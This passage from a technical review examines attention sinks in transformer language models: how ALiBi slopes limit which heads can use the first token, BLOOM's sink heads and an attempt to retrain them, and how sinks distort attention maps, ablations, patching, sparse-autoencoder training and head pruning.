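Without a penalty, the first token would need a lead of 6.2 at this distance. The flattest head's penalty raises that by only about one, while the steepest head's raises it to 354. The logits in Gemma's apostrophe head run from about −12 to 7, so a lead of 12 is plausible and a lead of 34 is much less so. On this estimate, heads 12 to 16 can use a first token 500 positions back as a sink, heads 10 and 11 are borderline, and the steeper heads can't.

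Near the beginning of a text, every head can use the first token as a sink. This may be why ALiBi made so little difference in Gu and colleagues' comparison, which used texts of 64 tokens and models with eight heads per layer. With a lead of 12, six of the eight heads could have used the first token this way throughout each text.

The penalty also makes a sink less stable. In other models, the sink's logit is a nearly constant threshold that a relevant token's logit has to exceed. Under ALiBi, this threshold falls as the text goes on, by 2 over 500 tokens in the flattest head and by almost 8 in the twelfth. A head that attends mostly to the sink early in a text may therefore start to attend to weak matches later.

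### Which heads have sinks in BLOOM

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured how much attention each head gives the first token in four BLOOM models, which use ALiBi's standard slopes. Between 31% and 44% of heads gave it most of their attention. These heads clustered in a band of head numbers, and the head at each number in the band had a sink in more than half of the layers.

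| Model | Heads per layer | Heads mostly on the first token | Head numbers in the band | Slopes in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 16 | 44% | 10–16 | $2^{-5}$ to $2^{-8}$ |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 16 | 36% | 10–16 | $2^{-5}$ to $2^{-8}$ |
| BLOOM-3B | 32 | 38% | 21–31 | $2^{-5.25}$ to $2^{-7.75}$ |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 32 | 31% | 22–31 | $2^{-5.5}$ to $2^{-7.75}$ |

This is good evidence that the slope matters, because only the slope distinguishes one head number from another before training. The number itself is irrelevant, since head 16 belongs to the band in the smaller models, where it has the flattest slope, but not in the larger ones, where its slope is 1/16.

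The sinks are in the heads with small slopes, as the reach calculation predicts. Schallon says instead that the band contains the steepest slopes, and that their penalties drive the heads to the first token. But in the formula and appendix of Schallon's own paper, the slopes fall from 0.7071 in the first of 16 heads to 0.0039 in the last. *When Attention Goes Blind* (Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues, 2026) lists BLOOM's slopes in the same order, from $2^{-0.5}$ down to $2^{-8}$.

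Schallon also states that the first position has a penalty of zero, which makes it attractive compared with distant positions. This may come from the way BLOOM's code applies ALiBi. Because the softmax cancels any shift shared by all of a query's logits, the code can replace the penalty with a bonus that grows with the position $j$ of the token receiving attention, as Schröder and colleagues explain:

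$$\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij} - m(i-j)\big) = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(s_{ij} + m\,j\big)$$

If we count positions from zero, the first token's bonus is zero and every later token's bonus is positive, so the first token is at the greatest disadvantage.

Reach alone doesn't explain why the band ends at head 31 in the two larger models, since head 32 has the flattest slope. A flat slope allows a head to use a distant sink but doesn't force it to, and the flattest head may be more useful for finding distant information.

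Schallon describes most heads as giving the first token either almost none of their attention or more than 80% of it, with very few in between. The sixth head in 18 layers of BLOOM-1.7B is an exception, giving the first token between 17% and 67%. That head has a slope of 1/8, so a lead of 12 would keep the first token's share above half for only 79 tokens. The single diagnostic prompt, whose length Schallon doesn't report, was therefore probably no more than a few hundred tokens long. With a much longer prompt, we would expect fewer heads to count as sinks.

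Accounting for slope makes BLOOM look more like rotary models than its overall sink rate suggests. In 18 of BLOOM-1.7B's 24 layers, 108 of the 126 heads in the band were sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* also found that in BLOOM-1.7B, as in five other models, the sink rate jumps where the first token's vector becomes very long. ALiBi heads therefore also seem to get the sink's key from massive activations, though the paper warns that ALiBi models may differ in other respects.

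### Retraining the sink heads

Schallon regards the sink heads as damaged and tried to repair those in BLOOM-1.7B. Schallon replaced each head's query, key and value weights with random ones, set its output weights to zero so that the head initially added nothing, and trained only these heads. The first pass retrained the 108 heads in the band, and the second retrained 39 others. A head counted as healthy if it gave the first token no more than half of its attention and its attention wasn't too narrowly concentrated.

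| | Original model | After first pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy heads, out of 384 | 242 | 341 | 379 |
| Perplexity on training text | 16.99 | 15.13 | 15.10 |
| Perplexity on 12 held-out prompts | 21.45 | 27.52 | 28.76 |

The sinks disappeared and the model got better at predicting its training text, but it got worse on the held-out prompts, short snippets of prose and code. Schallon attributes this to specialisation. When the first pass used C4, which is ordinary web text, perplexity on other C4 texts improved from 32.42 to 29.30. Even that model had a perplexity of 29.59 on the held-out prompts, and the model trained on Schallon's own selection of texts had a perplexity of 74.11 on C4.

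Nothing in random weights makes a head favour the first token, so a head with random weights can pass the health test without doing anything useful. The training was also very short. One pass through the C4 sample was about 540,000 tokens, whereas sinks in Gu and colleagues' models took at least a billion tokens to appear. The repaired heads may not have trained long enough to form sinks again.

The gain on training text doesn't show that the sinks were harmful either, because training almost any part of a model on a small collection of texts improves its predictions on those texts. When Schallon also reset the sixth head in 18 layers, most of which had counted as healthy, training perplexity briefly fell further, to 12.70. Schallon concludes that even healthy heads were in a poor configuration. A simpler explanation is that more trainable heads can fit the training text more closely. Schallon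 also trained sink heads without resetting them, which left the sinks in place, but doesn't report the perplexity for that run. That figure would have shown how much of the gain came from training alone.

"Collapsed" is therefore a doubtful name for these heads. Schallon also calls them dormant, which fits the no-op account better, and argues against treating them as redundant. One prompt can't show whether a dormant head is active in other texts. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* tested Pythia-410M on 20,000 web texts and found that the strength of sinks in its middle and last layers varied considerably with the text. A few of BLOOM's heads could still be permanently inactive. Three of them gave the first token more than 95% of their attention, and only tests on many kinds of text could show whether they always do.

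The repaired model inserted web-page markup into unrelated answers and sometimes continued French prompts with Python code, both of which reflect its training texts. Heads that had mostly been inactive were now adding such material where it didn't belong, which suggests that the sinks had been preventing this.

### Weights that round to zero

In exact arithmetic, a softmax weight is never zero, but computers store numbers with limited range, and Schröder and colleagues showed in August 2026 that ALiBi's penalty regularly exceeds that range. When a logit lies about 92 below the largest in its row, its exponential becomes exactly zero in the bfloat16 format; in 32-bit numbers, the threshold is about 103. Precision already deteriorates at 87.3.

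Schröder and colleagues call the distance at which a head's attention weights become zero its blindness distance. For BLOOM-560M they give 124 tokens for the steepest head and 22,358 for the flattest, assuming equal logits before the penalty. These values correspond to the threshold of 87.3, and the bfloat16 threshold would give 131 and 23,601. For a query at position 2,048, the end of BLOOM's training context, 36.6% of the attention weights in a layer are zero, and nine of the 16 heads give the first token no attention.

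This rounding makes almost no difference to the sink. At a distance of 124, the steepest head's penalty has already multiplied the first token's weight by about $10^{-38}$, and a lead of 12 can't make up for that. In practice, the head lost access to the first token about a hundred tokens earlier.

Schröder and colleagues suggest that underflow may matter more during training, because a weight of exactly zero passes back no gradient, while a tiny weight passes back a little. If so, steep heads could never learn to use distant tokens. But a gradient scaled by $10^{-35}$ would probably also be lost to rounding when it is added to the much larger gradients from nearby tokens. Schröder and colleagues leave the question to future work.

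Their training runs unintentionally test whether a model needs a distant sink. They trained models with 148 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, using different slopes or distance measures. In the passkey test, the model had to repeat a phrase from the start of a text after a long stretch of filler. The scores summarise accuracy over many distances, and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Penalty at distance 500, steepest to flattest head | Validation loss | Passkey, within training length | Passkey, beyond training length |
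|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi | 354 to 2 | 2.846 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Steep slopes only | 341 to 85 | 2.994 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Logarithm of distance | 4.4 to 0.02 | 2.883 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In the second version, even the flattest head could use the first token as a sink for only about 60 tokens, given a lead of 12. The model was clearly worse, though the steep slopes also removed direct access to all other distant tokens. It still learned, and its average scores on three groups of standard benchmarks were within three points of standard ALiBi's, so a small model can apparently manage without a distant first-token sink. Schröder and colleagues didn't measure where attention went, so the heads may have used other sinks nearby.

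### MPT and texts beyond the training length

MPT-7B, another ALiBi model, is harder to interpret. Schröder and colleagues report that its developers clamped the penalty, which reduces the blindness distances to 10 tokens for the steepest head and 2,000 for the flattest. The standard slopes for 32 heads would give 104 and 22,358 tokens.

At both reported distances, the penalty is roughly 8, which is far too small to cause underflow. A clamp that stopped the penalty from growing past 8 would help the sink, since every head could then attend to the first token from any distance with a moderate lead. But Schröder and colleagues also measured underflow in MPT, and such a clamp would prevent it.

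An earlier experiment suggests that some heads can probably still attend to the first token from 2,000 tokens away. In Xiao and colleagues' streaming tests, restoring one initial token to MPT-7B's cache was enough to repair its predictions. Their method measures ALiBi's distances within the cache, which held 2,048 tokens, so almost every query was 2,047 positions from the first token. If no head could attend to the first token at that distance, restoring it could not have helped. With standard slopes, the head with the flattest slope would give the first token half of its attention only if that token's score before the penalty exceeded the other tokens' scores by about 13.5, which is high but possible.

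The same calculation suggests that ALiBi models may fail on long texts partly because heads that rely on the first token gradually lose their sink. Schröder and colleagues found that perplexity rose sharply in BLOOM, MPT and Falcon-RW at about 1.5 times the training length, with no apparent link to the amount of underflow. The flattest head's penalty on the first token is 8 at the end of the training context, 12 at 1.5 times that length, and 78 at 20,000 tokens. Xiao and colleagues' method, which keeps MPT stable on very long texts, prevents the loss of the sink by limiting the first token's distance to the length of the cache. But the cache also removes most of the distant text, so the method's success doesn't prove that losing the sink causes the failure.

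### Where steep heads might rest

No study has directly measured what steep ALiBi heads do when they have nothing to add. They can't produce a small output by averaging many unrelated values. If all logits are equal before the penalty and the value vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the output in a long text has length

$$\sqrt{\tanh(m/2)}$$

This is 0.04 in the head with the flattest penalty, out of 16 heads, and 0.58 in the head with the steepest. The steepest head puts half of its attention on the current token and a quarter on the one before.

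A steep head could use a nearby delimiter as a sink. In the steepest head, a comma or line break five tokens back needs a lead of only about 4 to get half of the attention, and one ten tokens back needs about 8. Delimiters serve as sinks in rotary models. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) includes line breaks among the sinks in its survey of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads. But a delimiter isn't always close enough, and it would also need a short value vector in that head.

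The head could also attend to the current token. This avoids mixing information between positions, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* notes that such heads write values that aren't close to zero. They still change the residual stream, much as an MLP does, so they aren't no-ops.

Steep heads may also rarely need the sink, because nearby words are nearly always relevant to the next one. In the Mistral survey, about half of the attention that didn't go to sinks went to the current token and others close by. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, trained ALiBi models with slopes from 1/4 to 1/256. These models predicted human reading times better than a rotary model did, and an analysis of their heads suggested that different slopes help track different grammatical relations. This supports the idea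 that steep heads mainly use nearby context, but the models had only two layers of four heads.

*Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) showed that a steep ALiBi head behaves much like sliding-window attention, so models with sliding windows offer another comparison. Wu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both saw first-token sinks emerge mainly with wider windows. In narrow windows, the oldest token rarely becomes the sink instead, so a steep head probably has no fixed sink at the edge of its reach. Measuring the size of each head's output in BLOOM, grouped by slope, would show whether steep heads ever output almost nothing.

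### T5's learned biases

T5, a Google language model, learns its distance biases separately for each head. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) explains that the model groups distances into 32 ranges, narrow for nearby tokens and wider for distant ones. Beyond a distance of 128, each head's bias is constant.

A bias that stops changing with distance should make a distant sink much easier to keep. Suppose a head gives the 128 nearest tokens a bias 3 higher than the rest. The first token then gets half of the attention if its score exceeds those of other distant tokens by 8.1 at position 1,000, or by 9.4 at position 10,000. Between those positions, the penalty on the first token in ALiBi's flattest head grows by 35.

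Learned biases needn't favour nearby tokens. *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021) plotted them for a T5-style model and found that some heads had a strong bias towards nearby positions, while others had a large bias towards distant ones. A bias towards distant tokens would help the first token most just after the sequence passes the 128-token limit, when few other tokens are that far away. Later, hundreds of tokens would share the advantage, so a lasting sink would still need a distinctive key.

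Direct evidence is scarce because Gu and colleagues' relative-bias model trained too poorly to be informative. A well-trained causal model with T5's learned biases would show whether its sinks persist at distances where they fade under ALiBi.

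## Reading attention patterns when heads have sinks

Researchers often try to work out what a head does from its attention weights. Sinks make those weights misleading under every positional scheme, because a token with a large weight can add almost nothing to the head's output. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and another token a weight of 0.1. If their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the other contributes one of length 0.5. The second contribution is more than five times as large as the first, even though the first token has nine times the weight.

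### Value-weighted attention

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the vector that each token adds to the output:

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\|v_j W_O\|$$

This is value-weighted attention. Some circuit researchers use a simpler version, $A_{ij}\|v_j\|$, which leaves out the output matrix.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT, using the Wikipedia texts from Clark and colleagues' study. Separators, start tokens, commas and full stops received large attention weights but generally contributed little. For each kind of token, the table gives the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of $v_jW_O$.

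| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Comma or full stop | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

The more attention a separator receives, the shorter its vector tends to be. These short vectors help explain Clark and colleagues' earlier finding that small changes in attention to separators hardly affect BERT's loss.

For ordinary tokens the weights are a better guide, since in an average head the standard deviation of the vector lengths is only 22% of their mean. Some heads are exceptions, such as one in the second layer where the lengths range from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT also computes shorter vectors for common words, which a map of the weights alone doesn't show. A word's rarity has a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but almost none with its attention weight.

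### Cancellation and constants

Leaving $W_O$ out of the measure can give misleading results, because $W_O$ may stretch one value vector and shrink another. Including it fixes this, but lengths still don't show whether the contributions of different tokens cancel. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 0.50 and 0.45 in opposite directions, the lengths add up to 0.95, but the head's output has length 0.05. Projecting each contribution onto the direction of the output gives 0.50 and −0.45, and the opposite signs show the cancellation.

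Training can favour such cancellation. Guo and colleagues analysed a simplified version of their Bigram-Backcopy model, in which the head adds directly to the scores that predict the next character. Let $m_k$ be the number of times character $k$ occurs among the $n$ characters of a text, and let $\xi_k$ be the amount by which its value raises its own score. If the BOS token has an attention logit of $\alpha$ and a value vector $\beta$, and all other logits are zero, the head adds

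$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + m_k\xi_k}{e^{\alpha}+n}$$

to the score of character $k$. Guo and colleagues proved that at positions where the head isn't needed, the loss is lowest when $\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha}m_k\xi_k$, for any constant $c$. The terms with $m_k$ then cancel and every score rises by the same amount, so the prediction doesn't change. Value-weighted attention would still show a contribution from every character. The proof treats the character counts as fixed, so in varied text the cancellation could only be approximate.

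A contribution's length also doesn't show whether it carries information or only adds a constant, as attention to a BOS token does. Subtracting the head's average output over many texts before measuring contributions helps separate the two cases.

### An induction head at rest

In circuit analysis, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by identifying the heads and MLPs that produce it. One of the best-known of these components is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". At the second "cat", the head attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

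Induction takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head attends to the previous token and copies information about it, so the vector at "sat" records that "cat" came before. At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this record, so the head attends to "sat" and copies information about it to the current position.

When the current token has no earlier copy, the induction head attends to the first token and does nothing. Early circuit research on two-layer models described the first token as a default or resting position and displayed value-weighted attention patterns because that token's value vector is small.

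An average attention map can hide a head's function almost completely. Suppose an induction head gives the first token 95% of its attention when there is no match. When there is one, it gives the matching position 95% and the first token 1%. If 5% of the positions in a text have a match, the first token receives about 90% of the attention on average. The useful attention makes up less than 5% and is spread over many tokens, so the map looks like that of a head with no function.

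Olsson and colleagues therefore tested heads on random tokens, which rule out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. They drew 25 tokens, repeated the sequence four times and put a start token in front. The prefix-matching score is the average attention from a token to the tokens that followed its earlier copies. Three quarters of the tokens in this test have an earlier copy, so our invented head would give the first token only about 25% of its attention.

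*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured the prefix-matching score of heads in Llama-3-8B. About 3% of the model's 1,024 heads, or roughly 30, scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. Gu and colleagues' sink rate of 99% on natural text leaves only about ten heads without a first-token sink, so at least 20 or so of the prefix-matching heads must count as having one on such text.

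Other specialised heads need suitable text too. Gemma's apostrophe head shows its function only where apostrophes occur.

A description of an induction head also has to include its resting state, in which it attends to the first token. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a replication in two-layer models without MLPs. Scherlis and colleagues replaced a head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the loss from removing the head this recovered. For the earlier head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, so about a quarter of the effect depends on something else.

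### Entropy and attention rollout

The entropy of the attention weights measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It doesn't distinguish a resting head, which attends mostly to the sink, from a sharply focused one, because it ignores which token receives the weight. If one token gets 95% of the attention and 99 others share the rest evenly, the entropy is 0.43 nats, whether that token is the sink or a useful match. Perfectly even attention over 100 tokens gives 4.6 nats.

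If we leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the entropy of the resting head rises from 0.43 to nearly 4.6. The head now looks almost perfectly diffuse instead of highly concentrated, although the model hasn't changed. We can't tell from either number that the head is adding very little.

Attention rollout estimates how much each input token contributes to a later vector by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. It usually averages each matrix with the identity matrix to represent the residual connection. Let $s$ be the share of attention that later positions give the first token, averaged over the heads of a layer. Since the first token attends only to itself, its share after $L$ layers is

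$$1-\Big(1-\frac{s}{2}\Big)^{L}$$

With $s=0.8$ and ten layers, rollout attributes 99.4% of the final vector to the first token, even if that token's value vectors are zero. This overstates the token's contribution because rollout counts the attention output as half of the total in every layer. When heads add little to the residual stream, nearly all of the next vector comes from the residual stream itself. If the sink supplied 1% of the vector in each layer, its share after ten layers would be just under 10%.

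### With and without the BOS token

Test inputs need to follow the format used in training. Olsson and colleagues included a start token in the prefix-matching test but mistakenly left it out of a related test. They warn that without this token, some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores on random sequences.

Leaving out the BOS token can also distort ordinary attention maps. Without it, heads in Gemma 7B lose the token they normally use as a sink, and Barbero and colleagues got smoother attention patterns. Someone who saw only those patterns might wrongly conclude that the heads normally gather information from the whole text.

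Adding a BOS token can also mislead. Qwen 2.5 doesn't add one, so putting a special token in front of the text could create an input unlike its training data. Some prompts contain two BOS tokens because the user writes one and the tokeniser adds another. In the Llama models, a BOS token attracts attention even in the middle of a text, so two of them would probably share the sink. The map would then show less attention to the first position, even though the heads are no more active. The simplest check is to print the token IDs that enter the model.

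The positional scheme determines what else to vary:

| Scheme | Useful test | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Change the first position vector | An excerpt with its old position numbers may lose the sink |
| Rotary | Change the BOS token, or which token attends only to itself | Shifting all positions equally has no effect |
| ALiBi | Vary the distance and group heads by slope | A steep head looks active because the sink is out of reach |
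| NoPE | Vary the text length | A head with even attention may be counting positions |

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* traced GPT-2's sink to the first position vector, so a test that changed only the first word would make the sink look almost impossible to disturb. But in a rotary model such as Mistral, replacing the BOS token can remove most of the sink.

A survey of attention heads in an ALiBi model needs prompts of several lengths, whereas the survey behind the BLOOM repair used only one. In NoPE models, a counting head's diffuse attention pattern can be mistaken for inactivity.

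### Dropping the first column and cutting the edge

Many attention maps are easier to read without the first column. Omitting it from the plot is harmless, but rescaling the remaining weights can make noise in an inactive head look as strong as the pattern of an active one. For example, if a head gives 99% of its attention to the sink and 0.6% and 0.4% to two other tokens, the rescaled map shows weights of 60% and 40%.

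Averaging over queries makes the distortion from rescaling worse, because every query then counts equally. If a head is active at 5% of positions, the rescaled average mostly reflects the 95% where it is inactive. It is safer to keep the original weights, use a colour scale that makes small weights visible, and show the sink's share beside the map. Value-weighted attention has much the same effect without treating the first token specially, provided that token's value vector has a small norm.

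A common way to test a circuit is to cut an edge, which means removing one token's contribution to another position in a single head. For a sink, the result depends on where we cut. The hypothetical head in the account of no-ops had a sink with logit 4 and three other tokens with logit 0, none of which matched the query.

| Change | Weight on each other token | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.10 |
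| Exclude the sink before the softmax | 0.333 | 0.58 |
| Zero the sink's value but keep all weights | 0.017 | 0.03 |

Excluding the sink before the softmax moves its weight to the other tokens. The output vector then changes by 0.56, about six times the length of the sink's own contribution. A large drop in performance after this cut shows that the head relied on the sink to absorb attention weight, but not that the first token supplied information. Zeroing the sink's value vector tests what the sink supplies, because it leaves the softmax denominator unchanged.

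Clamping massive activations can't isolate one head's use of the sink either, because it disrupts the whole model.

### Zeroing, averaging and patching

Setting a head's output to zero also removes any constant it adds. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head can disrupt an MLP by shifting the effective bias of its neurons, even if the head has no meaningful role. Removing a resting head that adds the same vector at every position can have this effect.

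Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts, so a constant contribution survives. Suppose a head outputs a constant vector $a$ at 95% of positions and $a+u$ at the other 5%. The average is $a+0.05u$, so mean ablation changes the output by only $0.05u$ at the 95% and by $0.95u$ at the 5%, and the damage comes mostly from the positions where the head is active. Zeroing the output would also remove $a$ from every position.

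The average has to come from suitable text, because a head that is active mainly on code, like the one Guo and colleagues found in Llama 2-7B, has a different average on Wikipedia. The first position also needs its own average. In an early layer, replacing a head's output at the first position with an average from later positions could stop the model from detecting the first token and so disturb sinks throughout the text. In a model with absolute position embeddings, or a NoPE model with heads that count, a single average over all later positions also erases positional information.

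Olsson and colleagues distinguish full ablation, in which everything after the removed head can change, from pattern-preserving ablation, which runs the model once to record all attention patterns, then again without the head while forcing the recorded patterns. Pattern-preserving ablation keeps later heads attending to the same tokens, including their sinks. But it also hides the effect of heads that mainly serve to activate other heads. If we remove the previous-token head in an induction circuit, the recorded pattern still directs the induction head's attention to the right token, although the induction head could no longer compute that pattern without it. In a full ablation, the induction head could attend to the first token instead.

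Activation patching copies a vector from one run of a model into another, usually between two prompts that differ in one word. If both prompts begin with the same token, patching the first position has no effect at any layer, because the causal mask makes its vector identical in the two runs. This null result doesn't show that the sink is unimportant. To test the sink, we need to change its key or value.

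In GPT-2, a vector patched from position 10 into another position still carries a trace of its original position vector. Copying the first token's vector into a later position may also create a second sink there. Using prompts of equal length, with the changed word in the same place, avoids both problems.

### Leaving the first token out of dictionary training

Dictionary training, often with a sparse autoencoder, is used to find a large set of directions so that each vector in the model is approximately a sum of a few of them. The training loss is usually the squared difference between the original vector and this sum, so very long vectors can dominate the loss.

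Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B, the norm of the first token's residual stream is about 14 times that of a typical token in the middle of the text, so its squared norm is about 200 times as large. The first token accounts for roughly three quarters of the total squared norm in texts of 64 tokens, and still about 16% in texts of 1,024 tokens.

Leaving out the first position loses no information about the text if that position always holds a BOS token, but otherwise it discards vectors that depend on the first word. Full stops and line breaks can also have massive activations, so leaving out only the first position may not be enough. We could instead exclude vectors with unusually large norms, or scale all vectors to the same norm before training.

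The dictionary will be unreliable for any vectors left out of its training. Researchers often test a dictionary by replacing the model's vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions and measuring the increase in loss. If they also replace the first token's vector, they may destroy the sink's key and wrongly attribute the added loss to poor reconstruction of ordinary text. Keeping the original vector at every position excluded from training avoids this error.

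### A sink that carries the first word

Excluding the sink is safest when its vector is constant. Ruscio and colleagues varied only the first token of Qwen-2.5-3B's prompts, which shows what happens when the vector changes. Only three of the 20 sink heads they tried, all in the same layer, gave usable results. The last column shows how well the first token's identity predicted the head's output along its main direction of variation.

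| Head | Attention to the first token | Share of the output's variance in the main direction | $R^2$ from the first token's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 60.5% | 0.91 |
| 11 | 99.7% | 33.8% | 0.86 |
| 15 | 97.9% | 34.7% | 0.17 |

Head 10 gives practically all of its attention to the first token, but its output still depends on which token that is, so attention to a sink can carry information.

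The $R^2$ values are hard to interpret, however. Everything after the first token was identical, so all variation in every head's output must come from that token. The lower value for head 15 therefore probably reflects how well the regression could predict the output for tokens it had rarely or never seen. The paper also doesn't test whether later layers use this information about the first token.

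Ruscio and colleagues calculated the average cosine similarity between a head's outputs at one fixed position across different natural texts. The table compares the 10% of heads that attend most to the first token with the 10% that attend least.

| Model | Most attention to the first token | Least attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
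| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.40 | 0.49 |

When every text starts with the same BOS token, the outputs of sink heads are much more similar across texts than those of other heads. This is not the case in Qwen, which is consistent with its sink changing with the first word.

Even the Llama cosine, 0.66, is well below 1. If each output is a constant vector plus a text-dependent vector orthogonal to it, and the text-dependent vectors are unrelated across texts, then the text-dependent part is about 0.7 times as long as the constant. Much of what these heads write therefore depends on the text. But cosines don't measure length, so the heads' entire output could be small compared with the residual stream.

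A sink that carries information about the first word does not summarise the passage. In Qwen, a classifier choosing among four topics did no better than chance at the first position, as we would expect under a causal mask.

### Finding dormant heads

Measuring how much each head attends to the sink takes little compute and can suggest which heads a model could do without. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranks heads by their average attention to the BOS token and permanently removes the highest-ranked ones, except in the first and last layers. The table gives perplexity on WikiText and average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

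| Model | Pruned | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 64.8% → 64.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 10.2 → 13.6 | 71.6% → 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 67.3% → 63.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 64.9% → 64.3% |

The BOS method preserved average accuracy better than two standard pruning methods in all four models. But Llama's perplexity results differed sharply from its accuracy results. One of the standard methods raised Llama's perplexity only to 10.8, although it lowered average accuracy to 57.2%. The BOS method also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.3% to 52.4%, even though the researchers had used MMLU questions to choose the heads.

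Heads that are inactive on most exam questions may still be active on other text, and permanently removing them makes them unavailable when they are needed. This could explain part of the increase in perplexity, which depends on the prediction at every position, not just on a choice between a few answers.

In the later layers, high attention to the BOS token was a good sign that a head was redundant, but in Llama's early layers, removing individual heads with such attention sometimes lowered accuracy. In the early layers of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, heads with little attention to the BOS token were often dispensable too. Removing one head from a model with about a thousand is a weak test of redundancy, because other heads may compensate.

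Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a small head output was the best sign of an inactive head among those they tried, which also included short value vectors and low entropy. It is a more general sign because it covers sinks on any token as well as cancellation between values.

Different measures of inactivity often mark different heads. When each measure marked about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 19% of those marked by a value, output or entropy measure were also among the heads with the most attention to the first token. Random choice would give about 10%. Nearly all heads in this model have a first-token sink on ordinary text, so ranking them by sink strength may not help much in identifying the least useful ones.

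A threshold on first-token attention also transfers badly between datasets. The table gives the thresholds that marked 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive. The second measure is the length of a head's output vector divided by the average in its layer, and a head with a low value counts as inactive.

| Dataset | Attention to the first token | Relative output length |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.077 | 0.457 |
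| WinoGrande | 0.109 | 0.473 |
| PIQA | 0.265 | 0.435 |

The attention thresholds differ by a factor of more than three, while the output thresholds hardly change. When attention is the criterion, the layers where marked heads are concentrated also depend on the dataset. Marked heads made up over 60% of layer 23 on MMLU, but more than half of layer 3 on PIQA.

Text length may cause some of this. In the study's main evaluations, PIQA prompts contain no worked examples, while MMLU and WinoGrande prompts contain five. If the same formats apply here, the PIQA texts are much shorter, and early heads that spread their attention evenly give the first token a larger share. The low MMLU threshold means 85% of the heads gave the first token less than 8% of their attention. Heads in this model may have sinks on other tokens, which a search limited to the first position would miss.

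Fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of any of these scores. Counting the dormant heads in a base model may therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many its fine-tuned versions have. They may not be the same heads, though, because individual heads can exchange roles without changing the distribution.

### When the sink isn't a token

An explicit sink can make resting heads easier to recognise. In a model with a learned sink logit or a zero-value key bias, the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and the missing share shows how inactive the head is. Software that rescales each row to sum to one removes this information. If real tokens receive only 5% of the attention, rescaling makes their weights 20 times as large. The first column is still worth checking, because gpt-oss-20b has first-token sinks despite its learned sink logit.

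Output gates create the opposite problem for attention maps. A gated head can attend sharply to an ordinary word while its gate is almost closed, so the map shows a clear pattern but the head adds hardly anything. For the gates that Qiu and colleagues tested, a suitable version of value-weighted attention is

$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\big\|(g_i \odot v_j)\,W_O\big\|$$

where $g_i$ is the gate's value at the query position. If every entry of $g_i$ is 0.01, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 5 counts for 0.045 before $W_O$, which is half of what the sink contributed in the opening example.
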